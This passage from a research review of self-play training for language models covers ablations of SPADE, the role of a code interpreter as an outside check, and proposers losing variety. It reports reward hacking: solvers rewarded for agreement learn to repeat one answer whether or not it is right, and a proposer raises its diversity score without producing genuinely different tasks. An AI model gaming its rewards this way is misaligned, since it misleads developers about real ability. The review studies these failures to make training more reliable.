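### What happened without the documents or the memory

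The researchers repeated the games experiment with parts of the system missing.

| Version | Average of all eight tests |
|---|---|
| Full SPADE | 58.3 |
| Without documents | 53.5 |
| Without memory | 53.2 |
| Environments that GPT-5.5 wrote before training | 53.0 |
| No training at all | 50.2 |
| Without designer training or memory | 40.5 |

A variety score estimates what fraction of the environments in a sample are distinct. It was 0.68 with documents and 0.04 without, or about 68 distinct environments per hundred compared with 4. Near step 300, the version without documents produced the same rotating maze 41 times in a row.

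But variety alone wasn't enough. The version without designer training or memory still had the documents, and its diversity score was 0.70, slightly higher than full SPADE's. Yet this version ended up almost 10 points worse than the untrained model, so training on badly chosen environments can evidently damage a model even when they are varied. The memory also mattered about as much as the documents, although it contains only environments the model wrote itself.

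These comparisons have several weaknesses. The table reports the best checkpoint from each run, which the researchers chose using the same eight tests. The incomplete versions of SPADE peaked after about 111 to 175 steps and then declined, so comparing all the runs at the same late step would have made full SPADE's lead larger. Two of the comparisons also change more than one thing. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, wrote its environments in advance, without a record of which ones were hard for the solver, so its result doesn't show that a weaker designer is better than a stronger one.

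The content of the environments is another sign that training the designer matters. The designer's instructions stayed the same for all 400 steps, but the share of physics environments that gave away the necessary formula at the start fell from 25% to 5%. By the end of the run, the solver won between 20% and 80% of the time in about a third of the environments. The rest were too easy or too hard to teach it much, or were missing because the designer failed to write a valid program.

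### What the code interpreter contributes

Even without documents, Absolute Zero and SPADE are not closed systems, because they rely on a Python interpreter that people wrote and that doesn't change to suit the model. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this outside check matters by training a 4-billion-parameter model in a loop like Absolute Zero's, where the solver predicts what a program will print.

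The interpreter can reject programs that don't run or that print different output when run twice, and it can check whether the solver's answer is right. Pu and colleagues switched these two uses on and off separately. Without the interpreter's answer, the solver's reward was the share of its 16 attempts that agreed with each other. The proposer's reward depended on how often the solver failed, measured against either the interpreter's answer or the proposer's own. Before training, the model was right 14% of the time.

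| Answer that sets the proposer's reward | Solver's reward | Accuracy with the filter | Accuracy without the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| The interpreter's | Correct answers | 71% | 0.2% |
| The interpreter's | Agreement | 67% | 0.2% |
| The proposer's own | Agreement | 67% | 0.7% |
| The proposer's own | Correct answers | Not tested | 0.6% |

Rewarding agreement worked nearly as well as rewarding correct answers when the filter was used, but every version collapsed without it. When the solver was rewarded for agreement, it learned to give the same answer every time, whether or not it was right. When it was rewarded for correct answers, the proposer filled the training data with programs whose output depended on chance or on how Python displays numbers, so there was often no single right answer to learn.

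To separate these causes, the researchers repeated the experiment with a tiny language of 15 operations, in which every valid program outputs exactly one whole number. Without the filter, solvers rewarded for correct answers now stayed near their starting accuracy of 53%, but those rewarded for agreement fell to 38% and 18%. With the filter, accuracy rose to between 60% and 63%. Ambiguous programs therefore explain only some of the collapses in Python.

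When the researchers rewarded agreement and let through 5% of the programs that should have failed, the gap between the solver's reward and its true accuracy on the training problems rose from 0.16 to 0.44. Accuracy on separate test problems hardly changed, so a developer who watched only the test scores would have missed this early warning. When the researchers let through 40%, test accuracy fell to 0.4%.

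The strict filter prevented collapse, but it didn't keep the model improving. The solver learned quickly for about 160 steps, then more slowly from stored problems until about step 440, when it stopped. By then, fewer than 1% of the proposer's programs were entering the training data. A reliable check evidently can't make up for a shortage of new problems. Pu and colleagues suggest adding outside tasks from time to time.

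Other checks could make self-play safer in more fields. *Propose, Solve, Verify* uses a formal verifier, which proves that a program meets its specification, instead of tests that might miss an error. SPADE's checks are weaker in one respect, because the model writes the rules that decide which actions earn a reward, and the interpreter confirms only that the environment runs. This is harmless in an invented game, whose rules can't be false, but in a simulated physics experiment the model may write a wrong formula and then reward the solver for using it.

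### Proposers that repeat themselves

Several studies from 2026 describe proposers that ran out of variety. Hamish Ivison's blog post *Diversity as the bottleneck in self-play* reports a failure much like the repeated maze. In Liu and colleagues' summary of the post, a proposer without outside text settled on a handful of nearly identical programs. Rewarding diversity didn't solve the problem, because the proposer learned to raise its diversity score without producing really different tasks. Giving it outside documents worked the longest, but it is unclear whether they prevent the problem or only delay it.

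*GASP* found that variety collapsed at different times in different runs of the same method. Runs that stayed varied longer did better on benchmarks. A single successful run is therefore weak evidence that a method is stable.

*R-Diverse* (2026) suggests two reasons why repetition can be hard to detect. A system may compare each new question only with others in the same batch, so the proposer can return unnoticed to topics from earlier rounds. The system may also compare only the wording, but a question about two trains and one about two taps can look different and still require the same calculation.

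Outside examples can cause repetition as well. *CompassPlay* (2026) rewards a task if training on it would change the solver in a similar way to training on a set of reference problems. With reference problems from outside, this method had higher average accuracy than Absolute Zero in programming and mathematics. In the proof language Lean, *CompassPlay* used problems that the solver had already proved as the reference problems, and also showed them to the proposer as examples. The proposer learned to copy them, but an added reward for novelty reduced the copying.

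### How far a collection of documents can go

The documents that help SPICE and SPADE are fixed datasets. SPICE calls its collection "near-inexhaustible", but the passages contain at most about 120 million tokens. Its run used 128 passages in each of 640 steps, so each document came up about four times on average. SPADE needed only about 2,400 games and had 15,000 documents to draw on. Neither run was long enough to show what happens once a model has learned most of what it can from its documents.

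It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from new facts. Some of SPADE's documents come from DCLM, a collection of web text for training language models, so the Qwen models may already have learned from the same pages or similar ones. A passage might then help mainly by steering the proposer to a topic it would otherwise rarely cover. Researchers could test this by giving one proposer full passages and another only their titles. If both did equally well, the benefit would come more from the variety of topics than from new facts.

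If the facts do matter, the collection limits what the model can learn, as any fixed dataset does. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the base model sets another limit, because the designer can't write environments more complex than the model can express. They found that gains rose from 5.2 points with 4 billion parameters to 8.1 with 30 billion, but each of these runs also stopped after 400 steps.
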